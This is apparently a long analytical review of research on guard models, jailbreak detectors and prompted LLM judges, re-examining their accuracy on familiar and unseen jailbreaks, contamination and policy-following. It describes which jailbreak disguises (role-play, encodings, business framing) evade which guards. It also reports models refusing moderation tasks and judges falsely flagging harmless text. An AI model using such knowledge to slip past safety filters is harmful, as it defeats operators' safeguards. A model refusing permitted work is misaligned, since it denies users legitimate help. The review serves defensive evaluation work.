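Shen and colleagues found a defence that apparently reacted to the framing of a jailbreak prompt, regardless of the request inside it. Their jailbreak prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 but only 10.3% of the time against the November version, which refused even when the question inside the prompt was what 1 + 1 is. Small changes in wording then raised the success rate of the most effective prompt from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Shen and colleagues suspect an undisclosed safeguard, but they couldn't tell whether it was a separate system or part of the model's own training.

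A classifier can be worse at detecting malicious prompts from datasets it was not trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts, and trained simple classifiers on language models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out each dataset in turn, trained on the rest, and tested on the one left out. Classifiers based on three other language models had similar or larger drops, up to 16.5 points.

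Another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Several datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset was often enough to label a prompt correctly. This shortcut doesn't explain the whole gap, which was 12.5 points on datasets containing both kinds of prompt. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, didn't close it. Fomin's classifiers aren't commercial products, but any guard model trained on a mix of public datasets could learn the same shortcut.

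Researchers can measure the effect of a jailbreak's disguise by testing the same requests with and without it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) did this with 100 harmful requests and an eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard. The model blocked 72% of the plain requests and did substantially worse on 300 disguised versions, which used three kinds of jailbreak that its training hadn't covered.

A disguise that a guard model recognises can make detection easier. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) ran 35 guard models on the same benchmarks, including S-Eval, which has separate sets of basic harmful prompts and attack prompts. One of the models, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, caught 95% of the attack prompts but only 81% of the basic ones. If it had learned to recognise those kinds of attack, that would explain why it did better on the prompts meant to be harder.

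### Ten guard models on old and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as business or research work. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

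Young concludes that all the models get substantially worse on new attacks and that guard models should be judged mainly on how well they generalise. However, the public and new sets contain very different shares of harmless prompts. The paper's counts by attack category imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. These counts add up to the full 1,445 prompts and reproduce the reported accuracies, whereas the rows in the paper's table of sources add up to 1,545. A program that passed every prompt as safe would be 38.5% accurate on the public set and 6.9% accurate on the new one, a drop of 31.6 points, even though it would detect no attacks in either set.

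The overall results allow a rough estimate of how many harmful prompts each model caught in each set. The estimates are ranges because Young doesn't report results on the ten new harmless prompts separately. The paper doesn't separate results on public and new prompts for the tenth model, a community version of Llama Guard.

| Guard model | Drop in accuracy (points) | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
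|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard 7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |

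Young's main finding still holds for Qwen3Guard, which catches about nine in ten harmful prompts in the familiar set but only about a third in the new one. WildGuard, Granite Guardian 3.3, Nemotron and the smaller ShieldGemma also do much worse on new prompts. But Llama Guard 3 8B hardly changes, and it misses nearly four in five harmful prompts in both sets. Its reported drop of 26.2 points is almost entirely due to the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the two sets.

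The corrected figures also make Granite Guardian 3.3 8B look best for unfamiliar attacks. Young suggests Granite Guardian 3.2 5B or Llama Guard 3 1B because their accuracy dropped least. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B caught about as many of the new harmful prompts as those two and correctly passed 88% of harmless prompts, compared with their 66% and 64%. With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so small differences between these models mean little.

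Young reports that Granite Guardian 3.2 was wrong on about half of the harmful prompts but let through only 12.5% of them. Most of the remaining errors must have been outputs that Young's software couldn't read as a verdict. Granite Guardian began to answer the prompt like a chatbot in 11.1% of its outputs, and Nemotron did so in 13.6%, sometimes producing the harmful content they should have flagged. An operator who blocked every prompt that led to an unreadable output would stop more attacks, and probably more harmless prompts too.

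The new prompts also have weaknesses. Young, the paper's only author, wrote them and acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks that seemed likely to work. The models did worst on the 28 business-framed prompts, with errors in 96.8% of cases. Some of the new prompts may not be clearly harmful. One example in the paper is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access). A guard model that passes this question hasn't obviously made a mistake. The new prompts therefore differ from the public ones in style, and perhaps in how harmful they are, as well as in being new.

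A comparison within the public set avoids some of these problems. The models missed 8% to 24% of the plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, depending on the category, but 45% to 46% of the public jailbreak prompts, even though those prompts use well-known disguises.

### Have guard models already seen the test?

Benchmark contamination means that a model's training data included material from the test, which makes its score too high. Young suggests it as one possible explanation for Qwen3Guard's drop but says that the study can't prove it. Public jailbreaks have many chances to enter guard models' training data. Stepanov and Smechov note that the prompts Shen and colleagues collected now appear in many training sets, and Young's test included 400 to 500 of them. However, a model that had only learned a general style from similar data would show the same drop as one that had memorised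 the test.

Young also tested the guard models with seven versions of their instructions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point, while ShieldGemma 2B's varied by 20.7 points. Young takes this stability as a sign that Qwen3Guard understands harm in general terms, but that is hard to reconcile with the fact that it had the largest drop on new prompts. A model can perform consistently across different instructions and still rely on familiar wording to detect attacks.

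Neves and colleagues report what looks like a much clearer case of contamination. They tested protectai-v2, a detector with 184 million parameters, on 50 prompts written by a language model and on JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 200 prompts. The detector had an F1 of 1.000 on the 50 prompts, which overlap with public data, and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors. They conclude that it had memorised public examples and couldn't generalise to newer attacks.

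JBB-Behaviors contains 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all written plainly. It is part of JailbreakBench, which keeps its jailbreak prompts in a separate collection. ProtectAI's detector flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Fomin classes it as a dedicated prompt-injection detector, so it is meant to recognise attempts to manipulate a model, and a plain harmful request contains no such attempt. If the detector looks only for manipulation, these results are roughly what we should expect. They are better evidence that it doesn't cover plain harmful requests than that it fails on unseen jailbreaks.

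Neves and colleagues present the F1 of 0.000 as the best at any threshold, but a threshold low enough to flag everything would give 0.667 on this set, so the 0.000 must come from a fixed threshold. Their own system, GuardNet, reached 0.714, which isn't far above the score for flagging everything, and it raised false alarms on 53% of the harmless requests.

To measure contamination, Oblakov and colleagues searched their training data for test prompts. They found at least 27.1% of their Russian prompt-injection test there, along with 21.3% of the prompts from Aegis 2.0, another safety benchmark, and 10.0% of the S-Eval attack prompts. Their guard model caught 99.9% of the Russian injection prompts, missing 4 of 4,417.

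The overlap they found between the test prompts and the training data can't explain that score by itself. Even if all four misses were among the roughly 3,200 prompts that weren't found in the training data, the model still caught 99.9% of those. It may be good at this task, or those prompts may closely resemble the ones it trained on. Fomin's results make the second explanation plausible, since a classifier can benefit from a familiar dataset without having seen the test prompt itself. Testing on a benchmark with duplicates removed is therefore not enough to show how well a system will detect unseen attacks.

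### Do larger guard models miss less?

Size seems to matter less than training. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 models with 110 million to 20 billion parameters. The correlation between size and recall was only 0.21 and not statistically significant. Qwen Guard (4 billion parameters) caught 84% of harmful texts, while Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) caught 33% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard (20 billion) caught 25%.

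This test has little to do with jailbreaks, though. Of the 43,393 harmful texts, 31,583 were web texts labelled harmful because of their Perspective scores, so models did well if they agreed with Perspective. Only 257 came from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two sets of requests that chatbots should refuse. On HarmBench, Llama Guard 4 caught 92% and GPT-OSS Safeguard 81%. Qwen Guard's lead also depends on the researchers' decision to count its "controversial" label as harmful. Otherwise, its recall would have been 47%.

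Comparing models from the same family is more informative, because they are more likely to share training data and a taxonomy. In the tests by Oblakov and colleagues, Qwen3Guard's recall on the S-Eval attack prompts rose from 61% with 0.6 billion parameters to 65% with four billion and 68% with eight billion. YuFeng-XGuard-Reason caught 95% of the prompts at both 0.6 billion and eight billion parameters. The smallest YuFeng model did far better than the largest Qwen3Guard, though YuFeng's training may have included similar attacks.

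In the Llama Guard 3 family, the one-billion-parameter model caught 59% of the attack prompts, while the eight-billion-parameter model caught 42%. Young also found that the smaller model caught more, and suggests that larger models may memorise more of their training data. A simpler explanation is that the smaller model flags more prompts, harmful or not. In Young's test, it classified only 64% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 97% for the larger model. Setting the larger model's threshold so that it flags prompts more readily might close much of the gap.

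### Detectors that go out of date

Researchers can also test a detector on jailbreaks that appeared after its training, which is closer to real use than testing it on prompts written for the experiment. Piet and colleagues built a dataset of 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, all dated between February and December 2023. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month and tested it on the following nine. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

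That is a much slower decline than Young's results might suggest, and the way Piet and colleagues built the dataset helps explain it. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from 76 templates on one website. The researchers chose each day's templates by users' votes and added a different harmful request each time. Popular templates probably kept reappearing, so the later months mixed new templates with ones the detector had been trained on. The dataset also leaves out jailbreaks that work for only one request, attacks spread over several messages, and attackers who adapt to the detector.

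The detector did far worse on attacks of a different kind. Piet and colleagues retrained it every week on its own labels, which kept its miss rate at about 0.3% on the main dataset. When they tested the retrained detector on two types of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the dataset, it caught only 9% of one type and 12% of the other. A detector can apparently keep up with gradual changes to familiar templates and still miss most attacks that use a different method.

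Operators may not notice such a switch. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, built two monitors that examine a stream of attack prompts and decide whether any known source could have produced it. A source here is a particular attack method used against a particular language model. The monitors only had to tell unfamiliar attacks from familiar ones, not attacks from harmless prompts. One recognised 64.8% of the unseen sources as new, and the other 45.8%.

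## How does a general-purpose model reach a verdict, and does it follow the policy it is given?

A judge's prompt contains an instruction, a list of categories, sometimes a few examples, and the text to be judged. For the earlier remark about a woman being put in charge of a garage, the instruction might be to decide whether a forum comment breaks the rules, and the categories might be 0 for harmless, 1 for demeaning a group and 2 for threats. The comment comes last, and the model outputs a digit.

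The prompt also has to keep the model from treating the text under review as instructions. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares a guard model with three prompted general-purpose models. It gives those three the policy in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and states the task both there and in the message that contains the conversation.

### Why a prompted model might generalise

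The argument for judges is that a general-purpose model's training already covers much of what moderation requires. The model was trained on a large part of the web, including many discussions of stereotypes and coded language, so it may recognise MGTOW as a misogynistic movement even if the people who label training data don't. It can also infer a writer's intent. A model that can summarise the scene with the old thief and his apprentice can probably identify that the scene would teach shoplifting.

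*JudgeRail* also argues that a language model may need only a sentence to handle a new category, because it can compare the meaning of a text with the meaning of the category's name. A classifier needs new labelled examples, since it learns which texts go with which labels.

A general-purpose model has its own sense of what is harmful, reinforced by its developer's safety training, and this can conflict with an operator's policy. An operator might allow swearing, for example, or forbid medical advice that most people would find harmless. A model can do well on a standard test by applying its own sense of harm, because the people who labelled the test had a similar one. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the model would follow an unusual rule.

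### Reading a verdict from label scores

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which determines how likely that token is to come next. *JudgeRail*, by Ba, Fu and colleagues, uses only the scores for the first token of the answer. It keeps only the scores of the permitted labels and converts them into probabilities. Each label's probability is e^*s*, where *s* is its score, divided by the sum of e^*s* over all the permitted labels.

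Suppose the model reads the garage remark and gives these scores:

| Label | Score *s* | e^*s* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (harmless) | 2.1 | 8.2 | 0.27 |
| 1 (demeans a group) | 3.0 | 20.1 | 0.67 |
| 2 (threat) | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.06 |

The verdict is label 1.

This also gets a verdict from a model that would otherwise refuse the task. Suppose the word "I", as the start of "I can't help with that", has the highest score, 6.0. Since e^6 is about 403, the model would begin with "I" about 93% of the time and with label 1 less than 5% of the time. Discarding "I" leaves the labels' scores unchanged, so label 1 still gets 0.67. The researchers wanted this because Llama 3 often refused when given harmful texts.

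A verdict extracted this way may still be poor. The researchers tested the method on 100 texts, half of them harmful, using Google's Gemma 2 and a prompt that didn't specify an answer format. It made four errors, all false alarms. But Gemma 2 was not the model with the refusal problem. The paper reports the Llama 3 results only in an appendix and describes those models as overly conservative and poor at following instructions.

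Reading one token cut the time per text from between 0.2 and 1.0 seconds to about 0.1 seconds. However, it prevents the model from reasoning in writing before the verdict, even though JudgeRail's prompt instructs it to look for concrete signs of harm first. The method also requires access to the scores, which is easiest with a model the operator can download.

Newer models still sometimes refuse moderation tasks. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates of 7.9% for GPT-5.5 and 0.2% for Grok 4.3. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) excluded OpenAI's open gpt-oss models because they so often failed to give a usable answer. The smaller model failed on about 94% of texts under three sets of rules but on 33% under a fourth. The texts were the same each time, so their content can't fully explain the failures. Most of the failures were empty responses, and some may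 have been formatting problems.

### JudgeRail's results from 2024

ICLR rejected *JudgeRail*, and the models it tested are now old, so its results are mainly of historical interest. But they still show how much a judge's apparent ability depends on the test. The table compares four specialised systems with three open models prompted as judges.

| System | AdvBench (caught) | HateCheck (F1) | Long role-play prompts (caught) |
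|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 5.4% | 0.862 | – |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 10.4% | 0.934 | 6.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 61.2% | 0.892 | 36.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97.9% | 0.926 | 65.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B as judge | 99.2% | 0.910 | 43.1% |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 95.0% | 0.884 | – |
| GLM-4 9B as judge | 72.9% | 0.894 | – |

The paper calls AdvBench's texts jailbreak prompts, but they are undisguised harmful requests. Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint probably missed them because neither had a category for most of them at the time. The role-play prompts are a better test of jailbreak detection. Gemma 2 caught fewer than half of these, and Llama Guard 3 did much better.

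ShieldGemma offers the fairest comparison with Gemma 2, because Google made it by fine-tuning the same base model. Neither was consistently better. The prompted Gemma 2 did better on all three tests in the table, but ShieldGemma did better on ToxicChat's real user prompts, with an F1 of 0.684 compared with 0.584.

The judges erred mostly by flagging harmless text. *JudgeRail* reports between 4 and 20 false alarms for every miss. On HateCheck, Gemma 2 missed 31 hateful statements but flagged 472 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 41%. The imbalance was smaller on OpenAI's own moderation dataset, where Gemma 2 had 167 false alarms and 103 misses.

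Some of these false alarms happened because the judge followed its instructions. The researchers had given it Perspective's categories, which include profanity, whereas HateCheck's labels cover only hate. A judge that followed the policy and flagged a harmless statement for swearing was therefore marked wrong. When the researchers switched to OpenAI's categories, which don't include profanity, Gemma 2's accuracy on HateCheck rose from 86.5% to 89.5%, but Mistral's fell from 82.6% to 74.4% because it missed more hate.

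Adding examples of wrongly flagged texts to the prompt reduced Gemma 2's false alarms on HateCheck from 472 to 414 but raised its misses from 31 to 47. This small gain is probably an optimistic estimate, because the examples came from HateCheck itself and the paper reports the best result from several selections of examples.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to relabel the HateCheck statements that Gemma 2 had wrongly flagged as insults or profanity. With the new labels, Gemma 2 overtook every other system. This result is partly circular, because relabelling only Gemma 2's false alarms can turn its errors into successes but can't reveal new misses. GPT-4 is also a general-purpose model, and the researchers note elsewhere that it too often treats offensive but non-hateful HateCheck statements as harmful.

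### Changing the rules

Dong and colleagues built part of GMP to test whether judges adapt when the rules change. They ran more than 20 models on 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, written for news livestream comments, an esports chat, shopping reviews and a coding forum. Anything the rules don't forbid is allowed. For example, the shopping site forbids all insults, while the esports chat forbids insults about gender but allows most others. A judge that follows the rules should flag some texts on the shopping site that it passes in the chat.

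GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that models flag text that sounds toxic even when the rules permit it. That may be right, but the drop in precision is weak evidence for it, because precision also falls when violations are rarer. Judging by the paper's counts of each kind of violation, fewer than 500 of the 2,000 texts break the esports rules, while at least 591, and probably many more, break the shopping rules.

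If a judge caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 20% of the other texts under both sets of rules, its precision would fall from 0.79 with 900 violations to 0.57 with 450, a drop as large as GPT-4.1's.

In GMP, adding two examples to the prompt raised the average F1 of six models from 0.58 to 0.61. Letting the model reason before answering had mixed effects. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 0.60 to 0.65 but took seven times as long, and GLM-4.5 fell from 0.57 to 0.55. Dong and colleagues recommend turning reasoning off, but their strongest evidence comes from their other task, listing every kind of harm in a text.

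### Asking two questions about the same text

A better way to test whether a judge follows a rule is to give it the same text under two rules that require different verdicts. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, did this with three criteria:

- Appearance: does the text contain prominent offensive wording?
- Intention: does the writer favour or intend harm?
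- Demonstration: does the text itself give usable methods or details that someone could imitate?

A question about how to kill someone and get away with it is unsafe on intention but safe on demonstration, because it asks for a method without providing one. Llama 3.1 70B labelled it unsafe on both.

The researchers tested four models on texts from four moderation datasets, asking about each criterion in a separate prompt. The table covers only texts that should get different verdicts on intention and demonstration. It shows how often each model got both verdicts right.

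| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI's moderation dataset | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

A model that ignored the criterion and gave each text the same verdict both times would score 0% here, and one that guessed each answer at random would score 25%. All four models scored below 25% on ToxicChat, which suggests that they usually gave the same answer to both questions. On the original ToxicChat labels, which don't separate the criteria, their accuracy was between 90% and 94%.

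The models followed the criteria at least in part. When the appearance and demonstration criteria required different verdicts, GPT-5.2 got both right 80% to 86% of the time on three datasets and 58% of the time on ToxicChat. It could apparently distinguish rude wording from dangerous instructions, but had more trouble distinguishing a wish to do harm from help in doing it. The second distinction matters for moderating chatbots because a harmful prompt often contains no harmful information.

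The correct verdicts were derived from GPT-4.1's scores rather than labelled directly by people. The model scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive vocabulary and procedural detail, and fixed thresholds turned the scores into labels. Five people then checked 200 texts, including many on which the criteria disagreed. Their majority verdict matched the derived label 84% of the time for intention and 98% for demonstration, so labelling errors probably don't explain most of the failures.

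Gemini's ToxicChat results deserve less weight because they are inconsistent. Gemini judged appearance correctly for 82% of texts and demonstration correctly for 63%, so it must have judged both correctly for at least 45%. But it judged both correctly for only 16% of the texts on which the two criteria agree, and for 50% of those on which they disagree. These figures are compatible only if the criteria disagree on more than 80% of the texts, and Qwen's results imply at most about 65%.

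### Following a long policy

A platform's policy is much longer than a single criterion. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. *SafePyramid* tests whether models can apply many rules at once. It has 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third has about 33 rules written in the vocabulary of an invented framework, so that a model can't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

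The model has to list exactly the rules that a conversation breaks, usually five to seven of them. GPT-5.5 did so in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 58.1%, 30.4% and 13.7%.

These figures understate how accurately the models judge individual rules, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If a model judges each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 16 right in 52% of cases. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5's results correspond to about 96% accuracy per rule at the first two levels and 94% at the third. Its decline between the first two levels could therefore come entirely from having more rules to check. The decline at the third level suggests that familiar concepts help, although the invented policies are also longer and harder to read.

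Some errors at the first level look like failures to apply the rule. GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged a chatbot for a claim that the chatbot had only attributed to someone else or denied. It detected the rule's topic in the conversation but did not account for who was making the claim. More reasoning made little difference at this level, but at the third level it raised GPT-5.5's score by 14.5 points on a more lenient measure that also credits near-matches.

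Majumdar and colleagues tested judges on a real policy using ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts, many with images, that they labelled by hand. They gave the judges either short definitions of Bluesky's labels or the definitions plus longer guidance. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' detailed rules, so the longer guidance came from Hive, the company that supplies some of Bluesky's automated labels. Adding this guidance roughly halved the share of random posts that the judges flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

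With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. The reported recall rates imply that only 24 of these posts were harmful. Gemini caught 16 of them and Bluesky's system caught three. This difference is clear, but Gemini's lead over the open model Gemma 4, which scored 0.52, is less certain. The two models caught the same number of harmful posts and differed only in false alarms.

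The longer policy evidently improved some verdicts, but it is harder to tell whether the models applied its individual rules. Between 95% and 96% of each model's verdicts stayed the same whichever version of the policy it received, as we would expect if most posts are easy to judge. When the researchers asked for supporting passages on posts that Bluesky had moderated, Gemma 4 never cited about half of the policy's 177 rules. Many of those rules may not have applied to the posts, and the model may have picked the rules it did cite after reaching its verdict, to justify it.

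Examples of past decisions can partly replace written guidance. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemini label definitions and ten typical examples of each kind of violation, its F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with the full policy, but it cost 2.7 times as much. Choosing examples that resembled the post under review worked less well, because the models then flagged too much.

### Guard models that read a policy

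Developers have also begun to train guard models to read a policy at run time, which could combine specialised training with editable rules. One of the best known is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI made by further training its gpt-oss models to reason from a written policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes an internal test in which the model must label a text correctly under several policies at once. The larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the model it was made from and 43.2% for the general-purpose GPT-5 with reasoning.

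The training made less difference on ToxicChat, where it raised F1 from 0.767 to 0.793, slightly below GPT-5's 0.810. We would expect this if the training mainly improved the model's use of policies, since a model can do fairly well on ToxicChat with a general notion of harm.

SafePyramid is a harder test and adds a newer system to the comparison. The table shows the share of cases in which each model listed exactly the right rules, first when it was given the whole policy and then when it judged one rule at a time.

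| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The guard model almost never got a whole policy with exceptions right, but it came fairly close to GPT-5.5 when it judged only one rule. Its main weakness seems to be keeping track of how rules interact. However, judging rules separately requires a call for each one, and an operator would also have to organise the relevant parts of the policy for the model beforehand, as the benchmark did.

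Majumdar and colleagues compared two other guard models, Llama Guard 4 and Mistral's Shieldstral, with general-purpose models from the same families. Llama Guard 4 was trained on a fixed taxonomy, while Shieldstral was trained to accept different policies.

| Model | Policy | F1 on random posts | Safe posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 0.14 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 0.24 | 4.5% |
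| Llama 4 as judge | Bluesky's | 0.44 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 0.13 | 7.3% |
| Mistral as judge | Bluesky's | 0.35 | 1.6% |

Llama Guard 4 did better when given Bluesky's policy, so a guard model with a fixed taxonomy can still respond to new rules. It still did much worse than Llama 4. In the random sample of posts, Shieldstral caught 23 of the 24 harmful ones but flagged 34% of the whole sample. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, where harm was common, it matched its general-purpose counterpart with an F1 of 0.91. Both guard models were built mainly for conversations with chatbots, so they were at a disadvantage on social media posts.

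Another approach is to train a guard on cases in which only the policy changes. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) took records of AI agents' actions and altered the permissions in the policy, so that the same action could be a violation in one training example and acceptable in the next. Their four-billion-parameter model was 89.3% accurate on their own test and 71.8% on DynaBench, an older test of user-defined rules. DynaGuard, a guard model from DynaBench's developers, scored 80.1% on DynaBench and 64.1% on the AdaGuard test. Each model did better on its own developers' test, which suggests that even guards trained to follow new policies partly learn the style of the policies they trained on.

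A guard can also avoid reading the whole policy. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges policies in an editable tree. Its model selects the branch that applies, then judges the case under those rules alone. It was 93.7% accurate on 7,033 cases and averaged 58 milliseconds per case. SafePyramid's scores are much lower, partly because it requires an exact list of broken rules, whereas Jev-Guard's accuracy measures whether the overall safety verdict is right.

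OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this policy-reading model for subtle harms that small classifiers handle badly, for risks with too few examples to train on, and for uses where a well-explained label matters more than speed. But OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

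## Do judges catch more jailbreak prompts than specialised systems?

Judges usually catch more jailbreak prompts than specialised systems. Their clearer advantage is that they flag far fewer harmless requests written in the style of jailbreak prompts. The evidence is strongest for comparisons with dedicated jailbreak detectors such as Prompt Guard. It is much weaker for comparisons with guard models such as Llama Guard, because the two main studies, BELLS and its successor BELLS-O, didn't run guard models on jailbreak prompts.

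### How BELLS scores a system

BELLS is a benchmark from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, assembled 990 plain prompts for it, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful. The harmful set has 30 prompts in each of 11 categories, including fraud, malware, privacy and weapons of mass destruction.

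The researchers then turned these plain prompts into more than 5,000 disguised variants. Of the 4,165 harmful variants, 3,557 put the request inside a story or role-play, 548 changed the text itself, for example by encoding it, and 60 came from an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request meant for another.

The judges received little guidance. Their prompt told them to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one, without explaining their answer. It included no policy or list of categories.

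The BELLS score weights the share of disguised harmful requests caught at 25%, the share of plain harmful requests caught at 25%, and the share of plain harmless prompts not flagged at 50%. GPT-4 therefore scores 0.25 × 0.868 + 0.25 × 0.866 + 0.5 × 0.985 = 0.926.

| System | Disguised harmful requests caught | Plain harmful requests caught | Plain harmless prompts flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
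| GPT-4 as judge | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 as judge | 89.0% | 84.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 82.7% | 80.7% | 11.5% | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large as judge | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo (GPT-3.5 as judge) | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
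| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

A program that flagged nothing would score 0.5, and so would one that flagged everything. (The paper gives 0.66 for flagging everything, but its own formula gives 0.5.) Prompt Guard's 0.646 is not much better than the score for flagging nothing.

Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that misuse detection follows the "bitter lesson" that general methods backed by more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. They count NeMo as the best of the specialised systems, although it is a judge. If NeMo is counted as a judge, every judge scored higher than every specialised system, though the gap between Mistral Large and Lakera Guard is well within the margin of error.

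The overall ranking is weaker evidence about jailbreak prompts than the paper's title suggests. The six newer judges caught an average of 79% of disguised requests, about the same as LLM Guard, and DeepSeek and Mistral each caught fewer than LLM Guard or Lakera Guard. GPT-4 scored 0.226 higher than LLM Guard overall. Its better detection of plain requests contributed 0.216 to that lead, and its better detection of disguised ones contributed only 0.017.

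### Flagging the wrapper

LLM Guard caught four in five disguised requests but almost none of the same kind asked plainly. We'd expect the reverse from a system that looks for harm. According to the researchers' blog post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, some detectors flag any question inside a jailbreak template, even one asking for a hot chocolate recipe. These detectors respond to the story, role or formatting around a request, whatever the request is.

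LLM Guard's result fits this account. In the benchmark's score for disguised requests, story-based disguises count for about 70%, text transformations for 19% and machine-rewritten requests for 11%. A system that caught every story and every rewritten request but no transformed text would score 80.9%, and LLM Guard scored 79.9%. The researchers report that it did well on the more elaborate attacks but caught no requests in some simple encodings.

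The BELLS score doesn't penalise this behaviour because it counts false alarms only on plain harmless prompts, and LLM Guard raised none on those. Mariaccia and colleagues left out harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers because they thought the wrapper made even them ambiguous.

A commenter on the blog post questioned whether flagging such requests matters, since ordinary users don't write jailbreaks. On this view, a wrapper detector is a reasonable defence against unsophisticated attackers, as long as the chatbot refuses harmful requests that come without a wrapper. One of the researchers replied that people also use elaborate framings for harmless purposes such as writing fiction, and that a good detector should distinguish a story used to request a pancake recipe from one used to request instructions for a bomb.

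Both points seem right to me as far as they go, and which matters more depends on the product.

 A wrapper detector would do little damage on a customer service bot and a lot on a site for novelists.

### Objections to the comparison

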